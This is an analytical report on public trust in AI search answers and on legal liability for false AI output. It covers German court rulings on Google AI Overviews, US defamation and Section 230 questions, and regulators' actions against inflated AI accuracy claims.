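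Convenience and usefulness are plausible reasons for the growth of chatbots. Placement can't explain it, because people have to open a chatbot themselves. In open-ended answers to the Reuters Institute, people who trusted AI search answers often mentioned speed, and one called the result "usually close to what I'm looking for". In Pew's February 2026 survey, about three in ten adults said chatbots helped keep them informed, and 5% said chatbots hurt their ability to stay informed. These are users' impressions, and someone who never discovers the errors will also feel well informed. Still, people who keep returning to a product they can easily avoid are probably getting something from it.

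Low stakes may also partly explain why people use AI they distrust. Many of the Reuters Institute's respondents said they check AI answers about health or politics against other sources. Fortune (2024) describes a businessman in Alabama who used ChatGPT almost daily to draft marketing emails but would never have asked it about the presidential election. His distrust and use don't conflict because they concern different tasks. It is unclear how common this is, because the surveys rely on people's own reports of checking, and people say they click links far more often than they do.

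### Believing too much and too little

People can be badly calibrated even when their overall trust looks right. Suppose 91 of 100 answers are correct, and a user accepts exactly 91. Those 91 could include all nine wrong answers, which would mean the user rejected nine correct ones. None of the surveys compares people's trust with the accuracy of the answers they got, so they can't show whether the public trusts AI too much or too little. They do suggest that people find accuracy hard to judge. In AP-NORC's poll, 20% said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate, and 42% said it was difficult.

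Relying too much on AI answers is the more obvious danger, as with the AI Overview that advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid fatty food. But dismissing good answers can also do harm. Someone who gave up on chatbots after reading about glue on pizza would have got somewhat worse results from ordinary search on the propaganda questions in NPR and NewsGuard's test. AI Overviews also usually recommended care with appropriate urgency in emergencies, so a reader who ignores that advice, believing AI is always wrong, could delay getting care. The most famous errors also come from models that Google and Microsoft have since replaced.

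### Whether famous failures reduced trust

There is very little evidence that the rocks and glue answers of May 2024 made people trust AI less. AP-NORC asked its question in October 2023 and again in July and August 2024, and the share of Americans with little or no confidence rose from 61% to 64%. With about 1,000 people in each poll, a three-point difference could easily be chance. Even a clear rise could have had other causes, including worries about AI in the presidential election.

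The later fall to 49% doesn't prove that failures are harmless either. Over those two years the products improved and many more people tried them, and trust might have risen further without the bad publicity. Pew's data on people who avoid chatbots are also ambiguous. Gottfried and colleagues report that a majority of them gave possible inaccuracy as a reason, but Pew didn't ask whether they had seen a wrong answer themselves, read about one in the news or assumed that a machine would make mistakes.

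A better test would follow the same people before and after they saw a wrong answer. Google collects feedback on individual Overviews, so it could check whether people who report an error open more websites in later searches. It doesn't appear to have published such an analysis.

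## Who is legally responsible for a false AI answer

Someone falsely accused on a web page can sue whoever wrote the accusation, but when the accusation appears only in an AI answer, there may be no writer to sue. Courts therefore have to decide whether an AI answer is the vendor's own statement or a display of other people's statements.

Search engines have long had legal protection when they show third-party pages. *KI Flash* (2026), from the law firm SKW Schwarz, explains that in Europe they are usually liable only if they know that a page breaks the law and fail to act. Germany's Federal Court of Justice reasoned in 2018 that a search engine can't investigate the claims on these pages because it has no contact with the people who write them, and that the web would be practically unusable without search engines. The United States goes further with Section 230, a 1996 law that shields websites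 from most liability for other people's content even after someone complains.

These reasons apply less well to a written summary, because the vendor's software generates the wording and may produce a claim that appears on no page.

### The Munich judgment

A regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), considered this problem in a judgment of May 28. The claimants were a publishing house and one of its subsidiaries, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history. Google's autocomplete suggested the German word for "scam" to people who typed the name of the publisher's online shop. In January 2026, searches for the name with that word produced AI Overviews that began with "Yes". The Overviews described dubious business practices, listed signs of the supposed scam, such as subscription traps, and advised readers what to do.

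The system had mixed up the publishers with other companies. One of its listed sources was a law firm's warning that had nothing to do with either publisher. The publishers' lawyers complained to Google on February 2. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to the address they had used and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A search on February 10 still produced much the same accusations, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. Later Overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

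Google argued that it was only displaying third-party information, so it had to act only if a violation was obvious, and that the complaints hadn't shown an obvious violation. It also pointed to real customers who had complained online about the publishers' subscriptions and service.

The judges held that the Overviews were Google's own statements because the software had evaluated the search results in new wording and arranged them under new headings. More importantly, none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other companies. The judges added that only Google could influence the AI's algorithms, and that the company could check an Overview against the underlying pages without contacting anyone. They also found that the argument that the web depends on search engines did not apply, since people can still find pages without a summary.

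The judges also worried about a gap in the law. The publishers couldn't sue the linked websites over an accusation those sites had never made. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be responsible for a false claim that took some work to disprove.

The court did not decide whether a company's duty to check an answer begins only after a complaint. It said such a rule might be worth considering, but the publishers had already complained. The judgment therefore doesn't establish that Google is liable for every false Overview from the moment it appears.

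Google also had a weaker free speech defense than a newspaper would. The judges reasoned that an opinion generated by an algorithm doesn't express anyone's conviction, and that offering AI search is mainly a business activity.

The publishers got an injunction but no damages. The injunction bars Google from repeating eight accusations against the parent company and seven against the subsidiary, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google also has to pay 80% of the court costs. The judges refused to ban a claim that the publishers worked with a certain debt collection company, because it wasn't damaging enough to require Google to prove it and the publishers hadn't shown it was false.

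The injunction is a temporary measure, and a sworn statement can be enough evidence for one. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) quotes Google's reply that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and that it planned to appeal. In June, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the case as on appeal. Another German court relied on the judgment in September, which suggests that no higher court had overturned it by then.

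### Berlin and Aachen

Four days after the Munich judgment, a court in Berlin took nearly the opposite view of AI Overviews and AI Mode. LG Berlin II (2026) rejected a perfume company's complaint that Google's AI answers named cheap imitations of its brands. The judges thought a reasonably attentive user would recognize the text as a new format for search results and wouldn't expect Google to create content of its own. They also thought Google didn't steer the content of the answers, since it depended on what third parties had published.

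The two cases involved different law. A company infringes a trademark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication, and nobody would think that Google was selling the imitations. The perfume company also didn't argue that the answers had merged unrelated businesses. But the courts still disagree about control. The Munich judges emphasized that Google controls the system, while the Berlin judges emphasized that it doesn't choose the content of a particular answer. Both points are true, but for false statements, control of the system seems more important because it lets Google add checks or withhold an answer, which the owners of the linked pages can't do.

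A court in Aachen followed the Munich court on September 24, 2026, in a case about AI Mode. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, recounts that the claimant was a doctor who had recently left a university hospital. In August, a colleague told him what appeared in a search for his name and the German word for "suspension". According to Schebitz (2026), in *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen*, AI Mode falsely said that he had harassed his secretary on a business trip, lost his job and received a suspended sentence for sexual coercion. The system had apparently attributed another former senior hospital employee's history to him, although the linked newspaper articles didn't mention the claimant's name.

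The doctor asked Google to delete the text the same day, but Google declined, and a lawyer's letter didn't help. The court banned the three versions he had complained about, less than four weeks after he learned of them. It said Google could easily have discovered the error by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI. Reading the linked articles would have been a better test, since a model may agree with an objection even when the objection is wrong.

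In both cases, Google had received a specific complaint and had not adequately checked it. That makes these decisions easier to defend than holding Google liable for an error it didn't know about. But a right to complain helps only people who discover the error. The doctor learned of it from a colleague. Pfitzer advises people to save screenshots because the answer may change with the next search.

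Companies may have another option under competition law. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports that a Frankfurt court considered that false AI texts could unlawfully hinder a business under certain conditions.

### How much a warning protects the vendor

Google's lawyers told the Munich court that users know they shouldn't trust AI text blindly and can check the links. The judges replied that someone who makes a statement isn't normally excused because others can disprove it. German courts already apply this principle to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the front page. The judges also pointed out that an Overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

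Pew's browsing data showed that few people check them. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) adds that checking is harder when the system has made up a claim, because no page supports it.

The judgment doesn't settle how a prominent warning would affect liability. The Overviews didn't indicate that they might be unreliable, as the judges noted, so the judges might have given some weight to a clear statement that the system could have identified the wrong company.

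In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's false answer, even though the chatbot had linked to the correct information. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. It said that customers could claim the discount after buying a ticket, but linked to a page that said they couldn't claim it after traveling. Air Canada refused to pay. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) recounts that the airline argued the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". The tribunal rejected this argument and found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why customers should check one part of a company's website against another. It awarded about C$650 in damages.

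*Moffatt* is a weaker precedent for AI search than people sometimes suggest. The decision came from a small claims tribunal, and the customer used the chatbot in November 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so it may not have run on a modern language model. The airline was also describing its own fares to its own customer, which is an easier case than a search engine's description of a stranger.

Warnings helped OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*. In 2023, journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit. ChatGPT replied that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun rights group, although the case had nothing to do with him. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial, partly because it found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact. OpenAI warned users about errors, and ChatGPT had told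 Riehl that it couldn't open his link. Riehl soon established that the accusation was false and didn't publish it.

The court also ruled for OpenAI because Walters hadn't shown that the company was careless and had conceded that he suffered no actual harm. The case therefore doesn't establish that a disclaimer alone is a defense. The ruling is also hard to apply to AI Overviews, whose readers may not have chosen to use AI or noticed the disclaimer.

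Vendors who rely on warnings in court can also weaken that defense by telling the public that their products are reliable. The more people believe Google's statement that the "overwhelming majority" of Overviews are accurate, the less reason they have to check, and the harder it is to argue that they all know not to trust an Overview.

### What a claimant in the United States must prove

A person who sues for defamation in the United States generally has to prove that the defendant made a false statement of fact about them to someone else, that the defendant was at fault, and that the statement did harm. Courts presume harm for some serious accusations. To prove fault, a private person usually has to show negligence, while a public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

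Actual malice is especially hard to prove for an AI answer because courts would have to look at what the company's employees knew, and usually none of them has seen the answer before a user reads it. A specific complaint can make employees aware of the error, so complaints may matter as much in the United States as in Germany.

The burden of proof also differs. In Munich, Google had to provide evidence that the most damaging factual claims were true, and anonymous customer reviews weren't enough. An American claimant usually has to prove that the statement is false, at least on matters of public concern.

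*Wolf River Electric v. Google* could test these rules on stronger facts than *Walters*. Wolf River, a Minnesota solar company, says an AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it for deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies. Wolf River says customers canceled contracts because of what they read, and it is seeking at least $110 million. It filed the case in state court in March 2025, and Google moved it to federal court that June. By the end of 2025, no court had decided whether Google was liable.

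Unlike Walters, Wolf River says it lost business because people believed the answer. It may also be able to argue that it isn't a public figure, in which case negligence would be enough. But it would still have to show what Google should have done differently, and that the Overview caused the cancellations.

Defamation law doesn't cover most of the errors that have embarrassed AI search companies, because errors like the advice to eat rocks or the wrong year for the Bob Marley museum damaged nobody's reputation. A user who acted on bad medical advice would have to sue on other grounds, such as negligence or product liability. DLA Piper reports that product liability claims against AI companies have mainly concerned alleged harm to mental health.

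Such a claim could fail even if a court treated the answer as the vendor's own. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide which mushrooms to eat. An appeals court held that the information in the book wasn't a product for liability purposes and that the publisher had no duty to check it. AI companies could cite that case. A claimant could reply that Putnam didn't write the book, while an AI company builds the system that writes the answer.

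### Whether Section 230 covers generated text

Under Section 230, courts may not treat a website as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". The law defines such a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company that helps create a statement can therefore lose protection for it, even if someone else supplied the raw material.

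In an older case, the protection extended even to a misleading search snippet that Google's software had edited. A Google search for Colin O'Kroley returned a snippet with the words "indecency with a child" just before his name. O'Kroley had never faced such a charge. The words came from the entry for another case on the same page, and Google's software had shortened the text between them and his name. In 2016, a federal appeals court dismissed O'Kroley's lawsuit because the words came from someone else and Google's automatic editing hadn't added enough to make Google responsible.

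An AI company could argue that a language model also processes other people's words automatically, only more thoroughly. That argument is plausible if the answer closely paraphrases a page, but much weaker if the answer says O'Kroley was guilty, because the model would have added an accusation that the snippet only seemed to make.

Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that Section 230 might not protect AI output that goes beyond selecting or digesting existing content. Section 230's two main sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said it doesn't cover generative AI. These are informed opinions but not rulings, and the court in *Walters* decided the case on other grounds. Based on its wording, Section 230 probably protects a quotation but not an invented claim, and it is uncertain whether it protects an accurate summary of a false page.

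Vendors also have a constitutional argument. OpenAI has claimed First Amendment protection for ChatGPT, according to an opinion article in Live Science. The article favors the Munich approach, in which a system that points to sources keeps broad protection and one that synthesizes claims has a duty of care. The distinction is sensible, but many AI answers both point to sources and synthesize claims.

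A 2025 California law, AB 316, bars companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out an argument like Air Canada's. According to DLA Piper, companies can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it.

### Two people with the same name

A vendor's statements are hardest to distinguish from other people's when every source is accurate. Suppose a clinic's website correctly lists Anna Weber as a dentist in Bonn, and a newspaper correctly reports that another Anna Weber committed tax fraud in 2019. An AI answer then reads, "Anna Weber, a dentist in Bonn, committed tax fraud in 2019."

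Under the Munich judges' reasoning, Google is responsible for that sentence because neither page accuses the dentist. But the check the judges had in mind might miss the mistake. A program that splits the sentence into separate claims, as Xu and colleagues' grader did, will find one page that says Anna Weber is a dentist and another that says Anna Weber committed fraud. To catch the mistake, it would have to check whether both pages are about the same person.

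Whether Google was careless depends on what the pages contain. A careful writer would notice the difference if the newspaper describes a 60-year-old builder from Hamburg, but might make the same mistake if it gives only a name. The dentist could probably get an injunction in Germany either way, since German law doesn't require fault for an injunction. In the United States, she might not win damages for anything that happened before she complained.

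The result could change if the answer never says that the facts are about the same person. Suppose it says, "Anna Weber is a dentist in Bonn. Anna Weber committed tax fraud in 2019." Each sentence is true, but of a different Anna Weber. The Munich judges said that a court can ban an unstated claim only if it is factual and readers can hardly avoid inferring it. These two sentences would probably meet that test. The same words in two separate search results probably wouldn't, because people expect a results page to include different people with the same name.

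In 2023, Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft because Bing had combined his biography with the criminal record of a man with almost the same name. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, calls this kind of error "entity conflation". In 2024 a federal court sent the dispute to private arbitration, so there was no public ruling on who was responsible. The Aachen case was easier because the sources didn't name the doctor at all.

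### Arguments for and against liability

The best argument for holding the vendor liable is that it can usually prevent the harm most easily. The person an answer defames may not know the answer exists. The reader could check it but has little reason to, because someone else suffers if it is wrong. The vendor can check for mistaken identity, withhold risky answers and correct an error for everyone.

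American courts often describe negligence with a formula from a 1947 case. A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the chance of harm it removes multiplied by the size of the harm. As an invented example, suppose a search engine shows a million answers a day about named people and possible wrongdoing, and one in 100,000 does $5,000 of harm. That is ten harmful answers and $50,000 of harm a day. A check that costs a tenth of a cent per answer and catches half of these errors would cost $1,000 a day and prevent $25,000 of harm. Running it on all of the roughly 1.9 billion Overviews Google may show each day would cost $1.9 million, mostly for answers that can't defame anyone. The example shows why a duty to check the riskiest answers is easier to justify than a duty to check everything.

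Schneier on Security argues more broadly that liability is one of the most important ways for the public to demand accuracy. Liability would also raise the expected cost of overselling, which is low if a vendor can advertise reliable answers and then deny responsibility for the wrong ones.

The main argument against liability is that people would lose useful answers, since no vendor can make every answer correct. Techdirt warns that Google could remove AI Overviews in Germany, and that chatbot companies, which have no ordinary search results to fall back on, might leave countries that adopt the Munich approach.

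The Munich injunction doesn't require that, since it bans specific accusations that Google had a chance to investigate. Google also told the judges that liability would make AI search impossible, but they found Google hadn't supported the claim. The threat to withdraw would be more credible if courts awarded large damages for errors that nobody had reported.

Vendors that stay in a country could also become too cautious. A company that can be sued for a false accusation but not for silence has a reason to remove any criticism that someone disputes. A dishonest business could then get accurate warnings removed by complaining. The Munich publishers had dissatisfied customers, though the reviews didn't support the claims about subscription traps. An Overview that accurately attributed those complaints to the reviewers would have given the publishers a weaker case and still been useful to readers.

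## How regulators police claims about AI products

Consumer protection law mostly covers how a vendor describes its AI product, whereas a defamation suit concerns the content of an answer. A company can therefore violate consumer protection law even if its product never gives a harmful answer, and giving many wrong answers does not necessarily violate it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main enforcer in the United States, under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" business conduct.

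### The test for deception

The FTC still uses the test it set out in 1983. Sayyed (2026) explains how it works in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, written for the think tank TechFreedom.

The FTC must first identify a representation, an omission or a practice. An express claim such as "98% accurate" is easy to identify. For an implied claim, the FTC can rely on its own reading only if the meaning is reasonably clear from the advertisement itself. Otherwise it needs evidence of how people understood the advertisement, such as a survey.

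It must then show that the claim was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. It doesn't have to find anyone who was deceived, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) points out. The company's motive doesn't matter, so an executive's sincere optimism is no defense. Puffery usually doesn't count as misleading because reasonable people don't take it literally. A disclaimer can change what people expect, but not if the company hides it in fine print under a bold claim.

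Finally, the claim must be material, meaning it is likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC presumes this for express claims and for claims about central matters such as performance, health and safety.

Companies must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, a requirement known as substantiation. A study that confirms the claim later doesn't count. The more harm a false claim could do, the better the evidence has to be. A company that cites tests must have tests that show what it claims. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standards of evidence for AI performance are still developing.

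Google said tests had found AI Overviews "on par with" featured snippets. Because this is a factual claim about performance that refers to tests, the FTC could ask Google for those tests, and for newer ones to support its repetition of the claim in January 2026. Google might reply that a blog post or an answer to a reporter isn't advertising. A claim to "lead the industry in accuracy" would be harder to pursue because Google could call it puffery.

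Under the 1983 statement, the FTC should also look closely before it acts against products that are inexpensive, frequently purchased and easy to evaluate, because dissatisfied customers will punish the seller anyway. Sayyed argues that many AI services fit this description, though some answers are harder to judge than others. AI search is cheap and frequently used, but people can't easily evaluate an answer about a drug interaction, so the argument for leaving such claims to the market is weak.

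### A hallucination rate in Texas

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' records. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, which is the same rate. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, at least four major Texas hospitals used the product, and the company said it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries.

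The Texas attorney general investigated under state consumer law, but the FTC's steps are still useful for analyzing the case. The error rate was an express claim, and it was plainly material because it concerned patients' safety. A hospital manager would probably take it to mean at most one dangerous error in 100,000 summaries, or no more than 54 in the 5.4 million. But that reading depends on what Pieces counted as "severe" and on whether it counted errors per summary or per smaller unit, such as a sentence.

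Substantiating such a low rate takes a lot of work. Suppose a company checks n randomly chosen summaries and finds no severe error. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000, it needs

(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which gives n of about 300,000. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours of reading, or about 12 years of full-time work for one clinician. Software could screen the summaries first, but then the company would need to know how many errors the software missed.

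Texas concluded that the rate was "likely inaccurate", according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, and settled with Pieces in September 2024. The company agreed that whenever it advertises its metrics, it will either explain clearly what they mean or have an independent auditor substantiate them. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024), but Pieces paid nothing.

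Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed it had stated its rate accurately. The settlement didn't establish the true rate, so it didn't resolve this disagreement. It made future exaggeration easier to expose, because hospitals that know what a metric counts can compare it with their own records. But it added few consequences for being caught beyond bad publicity.

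### Enforcement since 2024

In September 2024, the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. Three were against businesses that promised customers large incomes from online stores, supposedly with the help of AI. A fourth concerned Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews. The FTC withdrew its order against Rytr in December 2025, after a change of administration.

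The fifth case, against DoNotPay, is the most relevant to AI answers. DoNotPay sold a service it called a "robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. The FTC only had to prove that DoNotPay had no adequate basis for its claims about the quality of its legal advice, not that the advice was bad.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, has its own AI washing cases. The table lists the main settlements that concerned what an AI product could do:

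| Company | Regulator | Claim | Allegation | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delphia and Global Predictions (2024) | SEC | AI helped guide investments | The companies exaggerated or invented their use of AI | $400,000 |
| Pieces (2024) | Texas | Under 1 severe hallucination per 100,000 | The rate was likely inaccurate | None |
| DoNotPay (2025) | FTC | A chatbot could stand in for a lawyer | The company had not tested this | $193,000 |
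| Presto (2025) | SEC | AI took drive-through orders without staff | Most orders needed human help | None |
| Workado (2025) | FTC | 98% accurate at detecting AI-written text | 53% accurate on general text | None |
| Cox Media Group and two partners (2026) | FTC | AI targeted ads using overheard conversations | The companies resold email lists | $930,000 |

All of these companies settled, so no court decided whether their claims were deceptive. The SEC has also pursued individuals. In April 2025, it and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases when contract workers did it by hand. Because criminal charges can lead to prison, an executive has more to lose from them than a company does from a small fine.

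Workado advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate, the same kind of claim an AI search company makes when it advertises an accuracy rate. The FTC alleged that independent testing found the detector right only 53% of the time on general-purpose content. If half of the test texts were human and half AI-written, flipping a coin would have scored about 50%. The company said it had developed the detector with blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but according to the FTC, the model was trained to classify only academic writing. The 98% figure might therefore have been roughly true for student essays but misleading for other kinds of writing. The complaint also argued, in the alternative, that Workado lacked evidence for the figure when it made the claim (Federal Register, 2025), so the FTC didn't need to establish the detector's exact accuracy.

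Workado paid nothing, but the FTC's final order allows it to make claims about the detector's effectiveness only if it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. Workado must also keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement. The email probably does the most to expose the exaggeration, because it reaches customers who never read legal news.

From 2023 to mid-2024, Cox Media Group, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works sold small businesses a service called Active Listening. They claimed it used AI to pick up relevant conversations from phones, televisions and smart speakers, then sent advertisements to people nearby. According to the FTC, the service used no voice data, and the companies instead bought email lists from data brokers and resold them at a large markup. Cox agreed to pay $880,000 and its partners $25,000 each to compensate Cox's customers.

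The final orders, dated August 26, 2026, last 20 years. According to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026), when the companies make a claim that the orders cover, they must keep both the evidence for it and any test or analysis that calls it into question for five years after they last use the claim. This requirement is especially useful because the FTC can demand the records, which raises the chance of exposure.

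The payments are less of a deterrent. In the earlier model, a company exaggerates when its gain G exceeds p × L, the chance of exposure times the loss. If the only loss is returning the gain, L equals G, and exaggeration is profitable on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 100%. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, though it can sometimes obtain refunds. After a final order, each violation can cost up to $53,088, so the main financial threat is to repeat offenders.

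In March 2026, a federal appeals court vacated an order that the FTC had issued against Intuit through its in-house process in a deceptive advertising case. PPC Land doubts that the ruling affects settlements, but companies that think they can win in court may now be less willing to settle.

None of the cases in the table was against Google, Microsoft, OpenAI or Perplexity. In 2023 the FTC asked OpenAI for information about false statements ChatGPT had made about people, but that inquiry doesn't appear to have led to a public case. The advertising industry's own reviewers, whose recommendations are voluntary, have been more active. They examined Apple's marketing of the new Siri, and in June 2025 they recommended that Microsoft change a claim about how much its Copilot assistant improved productivity, because the supporting survey measured only whether users felt more productive.

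Large vendors may have escaped enforcement partly because they hedge. Workado and Pieces published numbers that someone could test, while Google used words like "generally" and "vast majority". If regulators pursue only precise claims, companies have a reason to make vague ones, which are harder to disprove.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

In October 2026, several state attorneys general filed suits against OpenAI, alleging that it had misrepresented ChatGPT as safe.

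These allegations concern safety rather than accuracy, though the two overlap when a chatbot gives wrong medical advice. "Safe" is also less precise than a hallucination rate, so to show deception, the states will probably have to establish what users understood by the word or point to specific promises about how the product behaves. A promise to block certain material for minors, for example, would be much easier to test than a general claim of safety.

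The suits could still affect accuracy claims indirectly. If they survive early challenges, the states can demand internal tests and messages, which would show what OpenAI knew when it described the product. State laws can also impose penalties for a first offense, as Texas's does. At $10,000 per violation, a thousand violations would cost $10 million, which is small for OpenAI. But a court might count each affected user as a separate violation, and ChatGPT has many users.

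### The proposal on "suppression of accuracy"

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement that would apply deception law to AI answers in a new way. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump had directed the agency to address state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models". In its announcement, the FTC (2026) cited Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as an example and argued that federal law overrides conflicting state laws. Colorado's original act required measures against algorithmic discrimination, and the state has since replaced it.

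The FTC bases its proposed policy on the premise that AI companies have told consumers, explicitly or by implication, that their systems aim for "the best output possible given technological and resource constraints". Consumers therefore reasonably expect answers undistorted by a hidden agenda. The FTC argues that a company may be deceiving them if it steers its model toward an undisclosed ideological objective. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) explains that a company could avoid liability by repeatedly and clearly disclosing such objectives.

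As evidence that people rely on AI, the proposal cites a Forbes article reporting that in more than 90% of cases, people accept AI answers without checking them. This is plausible, given how rarely people click the links in AI Overviews. But as Sayyed points out, the figure shows that people rely on the answers but doesn't show what they believe about how companies train the models.

The proposal would do little about ordinary wrong answers. The FTC reasons that hallucinations don't "in and of themselves raise issues under Section 5" because they come from technological and resource limits rather than from a decision to work against the user. Sayyed supports this distinction. The usual test would continue to apply to claims about hallucinations, so a company that falsely advertised a hallucination rate of 1 in 100,000 could still be liable.

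The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), joined by 20 other attorneys general, warned against such a broad exemption because companies may eventually be able to prevent hallucinations through design choices. Some evidence already supports this. When Kalai and colleagues had leading models abstain if two attempts at a question disagreed, the models gave fewer wrong answers. A company makes a design choice when it rejects such a check to protect its accuracy score. It also makes one when it gives hard questions to a cheap model, though it could describe that as a resource limit.

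Critics with quite different politics objected to the proposal. Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), argued that it violates the First Amendment by making the government the judge of which answers are accurate. They imagined the same policy applied to newspapers, which also promise the truth and exercise editorial judgment. They accept that the FTC can police false claims about what a product does, as it did with Workado, but they object to turning a rule about honest advertising into one about how companies design their models.

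The three groups also noted that the FTC cited no survey or complaints to show what consumers expect, and that the marketing it quoted contains different promises. xAI sells Grok as "truth-seeking", while Anthropic describes Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". Sayyed considers slogans like xAI's puffery. The groups' objection is strong, because the FTC would need evidence of what people understood before it could treat such phrases as one promise by a whole industry.

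Another objection is that the proposal singles out certain objectives. Its examples include correcting "historical injustices" and promoting "equity", but it exempts refusals made for cybersecurity reasons. Sayyed argues that a hidden safety rule can frustrate a user's request just as much as a hidden political one, so the same disclosure rule should apply to both unless consumers expect only one of them.

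Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the proposal doesn't identify "a single false advertisement or deceived consumer". It adds that the FTC refused in 2004 to act against Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because that would have required the agency to evaluate the news itself. The International Center for Law & Economics asks for substantial revision, arguing that the proposal gives companies little practical guidance.

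Some commenters shared the FTC's broader concern. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) argues that the integrity of AI systems is becoming a consumer protection issue as people increasingly get information from them. That is a good reason to regulate claims about AI answers, but it doesn't settle whether the FTC should regulate the viewpoint those answers express.

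Comments on the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) closed on July 31. At the end of August, the official record still listed it as a proposal with no effective date. Even a final version would only state how the FTC interprets the law, and courts wouldn't have to agree. It could make hidden steering riskier for companies, but it wouldn't help anyone find out how often AI Overviews are wrong. The three digital rights groups suggested that benchmark results could substantiate claims companies already make, which would do more to reveal the error rate.

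### Accuracy claims in Europe and the UK

European consumer law uses a test much like the American one. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a practice is misleading if it contains false information or is likely to deceive the average consumer, and is also likely to affect a decision about a product. The directive allows obvious exaggeration. It also lets courts and authorities demand evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the company doesn't provide enough. This helps with AI claims because the company usually has the only relevant test results.

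Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, applied these rules to hallucinations. In June 2025, it opened an investigation into whether the Chinese company DeepSeek had adequately warned users that its chatbot could produce false information. It closed the case without a fine after DeepSeek promised clearer and more immediate warnings. The case is one of the few official actions anywhere to deal directly with what a chatbot company tells users about wrong answers. But a general warning doesn't include an error rate, so users still can't compare DeepSeek's accuracy with that of its rivals.

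The European Commission can also investigate under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large search engines to assess and reduce serious risks to society. In March 2024, the Commission asked Google and Microsoft, among others, how they were handling the risks of generative AI, including hallucinations. In May, it issued a binding demand for information about Bing to Microsoft, which it could fine for not answering. Such demands make regulators more likely to see unfavorable test results, although the public may not see them.

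The EU's AI Act will go further for systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring. Companies will have to state how accurate these systems are in the instructions. Ordinary AI search isn't classed as high-risk.

Since April 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue for misleading consumers, without first going to court. Alphabet's revenue in 2025 was about $400 billion, so its maximum fine would be about $40 billion. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of that fine would be an expected loss of $40 million. The chance may be far smaller, since regulators rarely impose the maximum and the CMA's first cases under the new powers concerned online pricing. British advertising rules also require companies to hold evidence for objective claims before publishing them, but the advertising regulator mainly responds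 to misleading advertisements by having them withdrawn.

### Rules about publishers and competition

The best-known European case about AI Overviews is an antitrust investigation that the European Commission opened in December 2025. The Commission is examining whether Google unfairly uses publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode, including whether it pays publishers appropriately and whether they can refuse this use without losing their place in ordinary search. The outcome doesn't depend on whether the Overviews are accurate.

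In October 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Google had "strategic market status" in search, which lets the regulator set rules for how the company behaves. The decision covers AI Overviews and AI Mode. The requirements the CMA proposed in January 2026 would let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews without leaving ordinary search, and would make Google rank results fairly and credit publishers properly in AI answers.

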